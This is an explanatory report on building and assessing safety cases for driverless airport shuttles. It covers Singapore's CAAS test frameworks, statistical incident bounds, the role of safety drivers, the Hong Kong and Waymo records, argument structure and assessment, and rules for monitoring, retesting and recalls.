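Singapore's Ministry of Transport announces trials of driverless shuttles in *Automated & autonomous vehicles*. These shuttles carry airside workers, as the illustrative shuttle does. The country's aviation regulator, CAAS, offers two test frameworks for such vehicles. Framework 1 is for vehicles with no record of safe operation at other airports or on public roads.

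| Phase of Framework 1 | Setting | Minimum distance | Task cycles | Incidents per 1,000 km, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Closed area, empty | 1,000 km | 1,000 | 2.99 |
| 1 | Live routes, empty | 2,500 km | 2,500 | 1.19 |
| 2 | Live routes, with load or passengers | 27,500 km | 5,000 | 0.109 |
| 3 | Live routes with remote operator, empty | 5,000 km | 5,000 | 0.599 |
| 4 | Live routes with remote operator, with load or passengers | 5,000 km | 5,000 | 0.599 |

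For a service that runs day and night, 30% of each distance is driven at night. Task cycles are jobs away from the roadway, such as loading cargo containers. In the initial phase, the vehicle must meet every requirement at least three times. After passing the last item, it must repeat the whole set at least once, because engineers often change the software to pass one test and cause the vehicle to fail another. In phases 1, 2 and 4, it must comply throughout, stay on its route, contribute to no incident and need no intervention to prevent one. Phase 3 tests the control centre in scenarios that include failed sensors, failed cameras and unsafe commands. The scenarios don't include a failed steering motor, brake or power supply, so the airport should add them.

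Framework 2 is shorter and applies to vehicles already used safely elsewhere. A model from another airport needs at least a year of airside service, 46,000 km and 43,500 task cycles across its fleet, and no incidents attributable to it. For a model from public roads, the distance is 100,000 km, and a separate safety assessment comes first. The vehicle then goes through closed tests, at least 12 continuous weeks of live running, control-centre tests and at least eight more weeks of live running. CAAS sets no minimum distance for these weeks, and using more vehicles doesn't shorten them. If the illustrative shuttle averages 10 km/h including stops, it covers 120 km in a 12-hour day and about 16,800 km in the 20 weeks.

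Both frameworks require two hours of live driving in rain of at least 3 mm per five minutes (36 mm/h) and half an hour in at least 5 mm per five minutes (60 mm/h). The shuttle parks itself when rain reaches 20 mm/h, so it can't complete this test. A vehicle that hasn't completed it may still enter service, but needs a safety driver in wet weather. To operate without one, the airport would have to ask CAAS to accept a test at the shuttle's own limit.

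### Where the thresholds come from

CAAS attributes its incident thresholds to "statistical modelling" without giving a formula, but the numbers match a simple one. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of driving d kilometres without any:

P(no incidents) = e^(−λd)

Setting this probability to 5% gives λ = 3.0 / d. For the 27,500 km of phase 2, that is 3.0 / 27.5 ≈ 0.109 incidents per 1,000 km. A vehicle with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of finishing the phase without an incident. CAAS also lists 50% thresholds, which use 0.69 in place of 3.0 and give 0.025 incidents per 1,000 km for this phase.

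The thresholds therefore follow from the chosen distances. Any vehicle that finishes a phase without an incident meets them, and they don't show that a rate of 0.109 is safe enough. That rate allows about one incident every 9,200 km. A fleet of 200 shuttles, each driving 120 km a day, could have 2.6 incidents a day at that rate. Most would be minor, because CAAS counts any collision or deviation from the planned route as an incident.

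Three details weaken the bound further. The vehicle can complete phase 2 by moving for 1,376 hours instead of driving 27,500 km, but the two are equivalent only at an average of 20 km/h. At 10 km/h it covers half the distance, and the bound doubles to 0.22 incidents per 1,000 km. The rain tests total at most two and a half hours, or 50 km at 20 km/h, so completing them without an incident supports only a rate below 60 incidents per 1,000 km in heavy rain. Finally, 5,000 task cycles without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,670. If boarding counted as the shuttle's task and each shuttle made 120 stops a day, that limit would still allow each one a boarding failure about every two weeks.

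### A safety driver in every phase

A safety driver stays on board in every phase of both frameworks, including the phases that test the control centre. The vehicle drives without one only after it has passed.

The results are still useful evidence of how the vehicle would perform without a safety driver, because an intervention that prevents an incident counts as a failure. If assessors apply that rule strictly, 27,500 km without a failure means that the vehicle avoided incidents without the driver's help. But someone has to judge whether a driver who touched the brake prevented a collision or was merely nervous. If safety drivers prevented nine incidents in ten and nobody counted those interventions, the upper bound on the vehicle's incident rate without a safety driver would be ten times higher, at about 1.1 incidents per 1,000 km.

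A crash count leaves out near misses, such as one in Singapore on 5 November 2026. An automated shuttle run by Grab, a ride-hailing company, was turning left in the Punggol district when a young girl stepped off the kerb. A woman nearby stopped her, and the safety operator took over to brake and steer away, according to The Machine Record's *A Grab autonomous vehicle nearly struck a schoolgirl*. Although there was no collision, Singapore's road regulator, the Land Transport Authority, made Grab pause testing at such junctions. The shuttle was testing a new route, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026).

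The best remedy is to replay each intervention in a validated simulator without the safety driver's actions. If the simulated shuttle hits something, the intervention counts as an incident. CAAS already requires much of the data this needs, including a record of every override and video of the safety driver.

Replays can't correct for a safety driver's influence on other people. Workers may stay seated because someone in uniform is watching, and a tractor driver may give way because the safety driver waves. These effects disappear when driverless service begins. The airport should therefore add a stage that CAAS doesn't require, in which the shuttle runs completely empty while a person in a following vehicle holds a radio stop button. Changi's driverless tractors provide no evidence of how passengers behave unsupervised, because they carry only bags.

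### Why small fleets run out of kilometres

Suppose the airport wants to show that its shuttles injure people less than once per million kilometres. Under the formula, the shuttles must drive 3.0 million km without an injury, or 4.7 million km if there is one injury. This target is not strict, because a fleet of 200 shuttles would drive about 8.8 million km a year and, at exactly the target rate, would cause almost nine injuries in that time.

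| Fleet, at 120 km a day each | Time to drive 3 million km |
|---|---|
| 1 shuttle | 68 years |
| 6 shuttles | 11 years |
| 70 shuttles | 1 year |
| 200 shuttles | 4 months |

All those kilometres have to come from the same software in the same conditions. If the supplier changes the driving software every three months, six shuttles cover only about 65,000 km on each version, enough to support a claim that the rate is below 46 injuries per million km.

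The same difficulty applies to Singapore's public-road vehicles. The 30 approved vehicles drove 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026 with no injuries, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). That supports an injury rate below about 16 per million km. The logistics and utility vehicles among them had no incidents in 5,700 km, but they might have had none even if the underlying rate were one every 1,900 km.

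### Hong Kong's three million kilometres

Hong Kong's airside fleet has driven more than three million km, according to Airport World, and neither of its two reported collisions injured anyone. Taken at face value, this record is just enough to support the target of one injury per million km. But the bound rises quickly under more realistic assumptions. One recorded event replaces the 3.0 in the formula with 4.7, and two events replace it with 6.3.

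| Part of the record | Distance | Injuries per million km, 95% bound | Collisions per million km, 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles since 2019 | 3 million km | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| All vehicles since the June 2025 collision | 0.7 million km | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Staff buses only | 0.3 million km | 10 | 21 |
| Staff buses since the June 2025 collision | 0.07 million km | 43 | 68 |

The second row starts in June 2025 because the airport decided that month to change how its buses make decisions at junctions, according to The Standard's *Airport to adjust autonomous bus algorithms after collision*. The fleet had driven about 2.3 million km by then. The last two rows assume that the buses drove a tenth of the total, which is roughly their share of the vehicles. Both collisions involved buses, so including the tractors' kilometres makes the buses look safer than their own record does.

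The airport publishes no complete log of incidents. RTHK reported that the airport gave details of the June collision in response to media enquiries, and Mok notes that an individual posted photos of the August one online. If two more collisions went unreported, the bound in the first row would rise from 2.1 to 3.1. An injury is harder to overlook than a scraped bumper, so the injury count is probably more reliable. However, all the buses involved were empty, so the collisions could not have hurt any passengers. A supervisor was also on board for some of the early kilometres.

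The last row is the most relevant to an airport buying a 14-seat staff shuttle. The buses in that row have not driven far enough to show either that they meet the target or that they are dangerous.

### Waymo's much larger record

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles (about 437 million km) without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The company estimates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.4 per million km, instead of about 1,030.

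An independent study of about 50 million of those miles also found that Waymo crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages differ partly because the studies count different crashes. These results are strong evidence that a level 4 system can be safer than human drivers on city streets.

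Waymo's record is very weak evidence in the safety case for another company's site shuttle, which has different software, sensors and brakes. The shuttle also meets pushback tugs and jet blast, and carries workers with tool cases. Human drivers on a closed site drive slowly, and injuries per kilometre may be much rarer there than in a city, so an 82% reduction has no obvious baseline to apply to. Even Waymo's own results may not transfer fully from one city to another. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

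### Ways round the limit

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a small fleet can measure them sooner. CAAS asks airports for leading indicators like these alongside counts of harm. If one near miss in 100 leads to an injury, the shuttle needs to show fewer than one near miss per 10,000 km, which takes 30,000 km of driving instead of three million. But nobody knows the ratio for a new vehicle. If it were one in ten, the same result would show only that there are fewer than ten injuries per million km, and the fleet can't measure the ratio until it has had injuries. Near misses are more useful as an early warning. If they double after a new route opens, the airport should investigate without waiting for injury statistics.

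Scenario coverage breaks the problem into parts that engineers can test. They estimate how often the shuttle meets each dangerous situation, measure how often it fails there, multiply the two and add up the results. If each shuttle meets one person a day who doesn't move out of its path, that makes about 8,300 encounters per million km. Showing that collisions in this situation stay below one per million km takes 25,000 test encounters without a failure, which is feasible with a credible simulator and a smaller set of track tests. But the sum leaves out any situation that nobody listed, and the list can never be complete. AWARD calculated that combining its 28 operational scenarios with every environmental condition would produce millions of cases, and it dropped some planned track tests for lack of time. Scenario testing is still the most useful of these methods for a small fleet, because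 it can at least show engineers what to fix.

Airports could also pool their records, which would accumulate kilometres much faster than any single site could. A columnist in The Standard writes that Hong Kong is sharing its system with airports in Singapore and Dubai. Framework 2 already allows pooled distance if the vehicles have the same hardware, software and configuration. But it permits changes for local traffic rules, markings and weather, which are among the differences most likely to matter.

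Framework 2's requirement for a record without attributable incidents also penalises fleets that have driven further. A fleet with one such incident every 100,000 km on average has a 63% chance of a clean record after 46,000 km, but almost none after a million. A new fleet would therefore probably qualify, while an equally safe fleet with a million kilometres behind it would almost certainly fail. The requirement also gives suppliers a reason to blame others for every incident. It would be fairer and more informative to set a maximum rate of attributable incidents and have suppliers disclose every incident.

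Prior evidence, such as fault analysis or the record of an earlier software version, can also reduce the distance needed. Bayesian statistics offers a way to count it. In the simplest version, engineers judge that their earlier evidence is worth b kilometres of injury-free driving, and the bound after d further clean kilometres becomes

3.0 / (b + d)

After a million injury-free kilometres on the road, the shuttle would meet the target if its earlier evidence were worth another two million kilometres (b). The arithmetic is sound, but the two million is a judgement, often made by people who want to launch. An assessor should ask what the bound would be if b were a tenth of the claimed value. Here it would be 2.5 injuries per million km.

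### Starting with one shuttle

None of these methods will prove a very low injury rate before launch, so the airport also has to limit how much harm it risks while it learns, and the same statistics can help. If every incident rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after d kilometres without an incident, the chance that the next x kilometres are also clean is d / (d + x). After the 27,500 clean kilometres of phase 2, one shuttle has an 88% chance of driving 3,600 km, a 30-day month, without an incident. If 200 shuttles drive 720,000 km in that month, the chance that none has an incident is under 4%.

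The real odds should be better if the engineering is good, and worse if the safety driver was helping without anyone noticing. Either way, the airport should start with one or two shuttles and decide in advance how many clean kilometres it needs before adding more. CAAS expects all vehicles of the same model to stop if preliminary findings show that the automated driving directly caused an accident. A couple of minibuses can cover for two shuttles while engineers find the cause, but the airport would be under much more pressure to restart early if it had 200.

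## Writing the argument, having it assessed and keeping it valid

When the test programme ends, the airport has survey reports, brake measurements and the results of thousands of simulation runs. The safety case has to connect each result to a claim, in a form that an outsider can check and engineers can update when the shuttle changes.

### Diagrams and plain text

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows the argument as a tree. Rectangles hold the claims, called goals. Parallelograms explain how the author divides a claim into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Rounded boxes give context, such as the operational design domain (ODD), and ovals give assumptions. A small diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

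A diagram of the safety argument makes gaps easy to see, but an arrow from a test report to a claim doesn't explain why the report supports the claim. Numbered text can include that reasoning, though a missing step can be hard to notice in long prose. UL 4600 allows either format. A practical compromise is a one-page diagram of the main claims, with numbered text for each branch.

The claims should cover the whole service, not just the vehicle's design. MISRA, a British body best known for its programming rules, published guidelines in 2019 that dealt only with the argument ISO 26262 requires. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) treats transport as a service and follows the vehicle through development, manufacturing, operation and decommissioning. A safety case that covered only the shuttle's design would miss later hazards, such as a technician fitting the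 wrong steering part in its fifth year.

### One branch in full

The main claim of the shuttle's lane-keeping branch might read:

*While driving itself within its ODD, the shuttle leaves its lane without a timely warning at most three times in 100 million operating hours.*

A warning is timely if the shuttle can still stop before any part of it crosses the lane edge. Without that definition, an alarm a tenth of a second before the crossing would satisfy the claim.

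The positioning target and the steering limit each allow one failure per 100 million hours, and all other causes together are allowed one more. Reusing the one-in-100-million figure for the whole branch would count the same allowance twice. At the combined limit, a fleet of 200 shuttles would have one such departure about every 38 years.

The argument divides the claim by physical cause. If the shuttle crosses the edge, its position estimate, planned path or map was wrong, or its steering or grip was inadequate.

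| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The position error stays within 0.30 m, or a timely warning follows | Tests on the route with blocked and false satellite signals; analysis of shared causes | At most 1 in 10,000 undetected errors affects satellite and lidar positioning together | An error of 0.35 m while the protection level is 0.15 m |
| 2. The planned path follows the middle of the lane | Simulation of the whole route; a separate check that rejects bad paths | The check does not rely on the planner's code or data | A path based on old position data passes the check |
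| 3. The steering keeps the shuttle within 0.20 m of that path, or the back-up regains control in time | Fault tree, fault injection at full speed, daily test of each motor | Shared causes make up less than 0.1% of each channel's failures | Both motor cables run through one plug |
| 4. The tyres grip well enough to follow the steering | Track tests on the slipperiest permitted surface, with the worst permitted load | The morning inspection finds any ice | The shuttle slides on a patch that the inspector missed |
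| 5. The mapped lane edge is within 0.20 m of the real one | A dated survey, repeated after any painting | The airport reports painting before the next trip | A contractor repaints the line 0.30 m away |

Claims 1, 3 and 5 together use up all the spare width on a straight, so claim 2 requires the path to follow the middle of the lane. A path that moved 0.10 m off the middle to avoid a drain would stay inside the lane, but the total would exceed the spare width. Bends need their own version of the table, with the smaller limits calculated earlier.

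Driving alone can't prove the main claim, because 200 shuttles would need about 114 years to provide enough evidence. This branch of the argument therefore relies on analysis. Its weakest part is the "1 in 10,000" assumption in claim 1, which nobody has measured for a vehicle like this. The case should mark that figure as unproven and name the person responsible for improving it.

### Four organisations and one lane

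No single company controls everything the branch depends on.

| Organisation | What it answers for | Typical gap at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maker | Steering, brakes and tyres (claims 3 and 4) | Its failure rates assume gentler steering commands than the driving software sends |
| Developer of the automated driving system (ADS) | Positioning and path planning (claims 1 and 2) | A software update changes how hard the steering motors work |
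| Site operator | Lane, markings, ice inspection and works notices (claims 4 and 5) | A contractor repaints at night and nobody updates the map |
| Employer of the riders | Training, loading and working hours | Staff put heavy equipment behind the rear axle, which reduces front-tyre grip |

Suppose the airport narrows the lane to 3.3 m to make room for a cable duct, leaving the shuttle 0.10 m less clearance on each side. The steering, positioning and mapping errors all stay within their own limits, and no supplier is at fault, but the three errors combined can now take the shuttle out of the lane.

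To prevent this, the case should name an owner for each assumption, who must warn the other owners before changing anything the assumption covers. One organisation also has to own the whole argument. On an apron, this should be the site operator, because it controls the lane and can stop the shuttles. Its contract must give it access to the suppliers' failure data.

CAAS sets out duties for the airport and for the firms that develop and run driverless vehicles, but none for the airlines and contractors whose staff ride in them. The airport could set duties for these employers as a condition of access to the shuttle.

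### Cases that rely on a safety driver

British trials produced some of the few public safety cases, at least in abridged form. One is *StreetWise* (2019), which TRL, a transport research company, wrote with FiveAI, the developer of the driving system. The case covers trials of modified Ford Mondeos on an 11 km route between Croydon and Bromley, in south London. It calls the safety driver "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving. A test engineer sat beside the driver and monitored the system's health.

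TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) describes a less demanding trial. A Nissan minibus drove less than a mile through a development in Greenwich with a 5 mph speed limit. A safety driver, a software engineer and a steward were on board, and marshals stood along the route. StreetDrone supplied both the driving system and the safety drivers meant to catch its mistakes, and also signed off the drivers' competence.

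These were reasonable cases for trials. But removing the safety driver from the StreetWise case would also remove the main protection against every failure of the driving system. The published versions list risks and describe precautions without giving failure rates or test results, so readers can't judge how much the driver had to compensate for.

A safety driver can also cause a collision. On 17 January 2026, an automated vehicle on test in Singapore detected an object that wasn't there and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer saw no reason for the manoeuvre and took over, and the vehicle hit a road divider. According to LTA (2026), a simulation showed that the vehicle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely by itself. A safety case that relies on a safety driver therefore needs evidence about bad interventions as well as missed ones.

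Published safety cases for driverless operation replace the claims that relied on a driver with other claims. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework*, first published in 2021, has separate branches for driving well, handling faults safely, improving continuously, resisting misuse and running a trustworthy organisation. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how the company decides that the remaining risk is reasonable. Both are better models for the shuttle than the London cases, but the companies mostly publish the structure of the argument and keep the detailed evidence private. An airport can copy the structure, but it will have to demand the evidence from its own supplier.

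### What assessors and authorities check

Under UL 4600, an independent assessor judges the safety case but does not certify that the shuttle is safe. The standard lists many topics, graded from mandatory to recommended. The assessor checks that the case covers each topic or gives a good reason for leaving it out, then traces selected claims to their evidence. The assessor may work for the same company if sufficiently independent of the project. Since UL 4600 sets no maximum risk, an assessor could approve a well-argued case for a risk target that the airport's workers would reject.

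*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes scoring individual claims on whether the organisation has a written process that would support the claim and, separately, on whether people have followed it. For the shuttle's map, the written process is a rule requiring a new survey after painting. Assessors can check whether people have followed the rule by comparing painting records with survey dates.

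Once UN Regulation 185 is in force, the authority will examine the manufacturer too. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it will review the safety case and audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News (2026) reports that the audited safety management system must cover the ADS's whole life cycle.

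Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would verify that the company's safety policy states its principles, recognises the risks, describes who is in charge, shows commitment and explains how the company engages its staff. A company could satisfy much of this with a well-written document. An auditor would learn more by asking when somebody last delayed a launch for safety reasons, and what happened to that person afterwards.

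The drafting group discussed a provision on authorities' competencies, and the British representative explained that it applies only to the authority granting an approval (GlobalAutoRegs). Countries that recognise the approval will be relying on another country's assessors, so much will depend on which authority grants it. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed harmonising the audit provisions and requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

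### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser failed to scrutinise the work properly.

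Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents better than other methods do.

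Airports face the same temptation. After three million kilometres, a manager in Hong Kong could easily conclude that the buses are safe anyway, even though tractors drove most of that distance.

One reply is to include counter-arguments in the safety case. The last column of the lane-keeping table does this, and the 2021 edition of the GSN standard added notation for showing challenges to a claim. The airport should also pay a separate team to argue that the shuttle will leave its lane. A good team might ask what happens if someone entered the wrong coordinates for the satellite reference station, shifting both the original map survey and the shuttle's live positions by 0.40 m. The two errors would cancel out, so the shuttle would drive down the middle of the lane and pass its tests. If a technician corrected the coordinates a year later, the live satellite position would be right but the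 map would still be wrong, and the shuttle would steer towards a path 0.40 m to one side unless its lidar detected the disagreement. A new survey using the same station before the correction would not have found the problem.

Independent assessment is another safeguard, but the Nimrod safety case had an adviser who was only nominally independent. In London, TRL helped to write the StreetWise safety case and was also the project's independent safety assessor. The insurer Direct Line also reviewed each stage and had its own money at risk, but it too was a member of the project consortium. For the shuttle, the aviation regulator should approve the choice of assessor, and the assessor's fee should not depend on the launch date. Workers' safety representatives should receive the assessor's findings directly.

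The most useful reply is to measure whether the claims hold in service. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which tie a claim to a number that engineers can track. Suppose claim 3 implies that a shuttle strays more than 0.20 m from its path at most once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 200 runs 16,800 hours a week, so engineers should expect about 1.7 such events. If the claim is true, six or more would happen in fewer than 1% of weeks, so six is a sensible trigger for an investigation. For the main claim, a single lane departure without warning is enough to trigger one, because if that claim were true, the fleet would have only a 2.6% chance of such an event in its first year.

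These measures do not remove the bias that Leveson describes. The opposing team can become a formality, and indicators cover only what somebody thought to measure. But a launch team with no safety case would have the same bias, and there would be no written claim that anyone could show to be false.

### Monitoring and retesting under Singapore's rules

CAAS requires the vehicle's data recorder to run whenever the vehicle is in use. The record must include what the vehicle detected and how it responded from 90 seconds before an incident to 30 seconds after it. A vehicle that runs out of storage should come to a safe stop. Vehicle operators send the airport a standard set of safety data every month, and CAAS approves the indicators, alert levels and targets.

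The minimum storage time is only 30 days. If an analyst receives January's data in early February and notices something odd that happened on 2 January, the full recording may already have been deleted. A minimum of 90 days would be safer, with no deletion while anyone is investigating.

CAAS also lists changes that call for new tests.

| Change | What CAAS expects |
|---|---|
| Different sensors or cameras | May have to repeat the first phase of testing, but not the later ones |
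| Software that changes how sensor data affect safety-critical functions | The same |
| Regular updates and security patches that leave core functions alone | No repeat |
| Settings such as acceleration, deceleration and turning radius | No repeat of the first phase |
| Longer hours, such as evening service | The relevant phases, during the new hours |
| A new route or environment | Tests that the airport sets |
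| Changes that affect remote monitoring or control | Possibly additional tests |

The exemption for settings is too broad. If passengers complain about hard stops, an engineer might halve the shuttle's maximum braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s² by changing only one number in the code. The stopping distance from 20 km/h would then grow from about 6 m to 9 m, and if a worker stepped out 8 m ahead, the shuttle would hit them at about 8 km/h.

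The exemption for regular updates relies on someone judging correctly that the core functions are unaffected. Volvo's camera update, which introduced a brake defect, shows how that can go wrong. The airport should instead identify which claims in the safety case a change could affect and repeat the tests that support them. If nobody can trace the change to particular claims, the shuttle should repeat the whole first phase.

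### Stopping and restarting the fleet

Each airport in Singapore should set its own limits on safety violations and suspend any vehicle or group that exceeds them. CAAS's rule on stopping every vehicle of the same model applies only when the automated driving appears to have directly caused an accident or incident.

Service may restart after an accident when any one of three conditions holds: the airport is satisfied that all the safety issues are resolved, the vehicle did not contribute to the accident, or the cause is not systematic across the fleet. The last condition is sensible for a loose connector on one shuttle, but it is also the easiest to misuse, because nearly every fault looks isolated in the first few days. The supplier should have to inspect other vehicles for the same fault before anyone relies on this condition.

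Singapore's "directly caused" test is also narrow. The airport blamed Hong Kong's second bus collision on an officer's mistaken command, so a similar accident in Singapore might not trigger a fleet-wide stop, even though any bus that carried out unsafe commands would still be dangerous. The shuttle's rule should stop the fleet whenever an event contradicts a claim about all the vehicles, regardless of who made the first mistake.

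The airport also makes the restart decision while passengers are waiting and replacement drivers are costing money. Its duty safety manager should therefore make that decision, and should not report to whoever runs the shuttle service.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's freeway recalls show how hard it is to revise a safety case in service, although outsiders have to infer which claims failed. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April 2026, the day after the last of them. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on a fix. Waymo let cars in other regions keep using freeways until 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents,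 and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June.

The first response treated the problem as local, but the failed claim, presumably something like "the car recognises a closed freeway", applied wherever the cars drove. The recall eventually covered all 3,871 cars with that generation of the driving system. An airport whose supplier also serves other sites likewise has an interest in hearing about failures there. US recall filings are public, but a shuttle built only for aprons may have no public recall system, so the contract should require the supplier to tell the airport within a day about safety defects found at any site.

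After the June fix, Waymo recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents in 40 days before it stopped freeway driving again. A limit set in advance could have prompted an earlier stop. For example, if the company had expected the fix to reduce such incidents to one a year, the chance of two or more in a month would have been about 0.3%.

Rivers reports that Waymo's interim remedy in November was to take its cars off freeways. This is a sound way to revise a safety case, because it withdraws the claim that the cars are safe there until there is evidence for it. Regulatory reporting also keeps such problems visible. When Waymo recalled its cars because of a problem with flooded roads, it had only an interim remedy, so NHTSA required an amended report describing the final one.

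The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A test of whether the car obeys hand signals could easily miss this problem, since the officer would normally stay in view. On an apron, a passing tractor could similarly hide a marshal. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

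Installing an update may not solve the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for school buses but set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had already received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The shuttle's safety case should therefore record the date when the last vehicle received each repair and the date when enough service data had accumulated to show that the repair worked.
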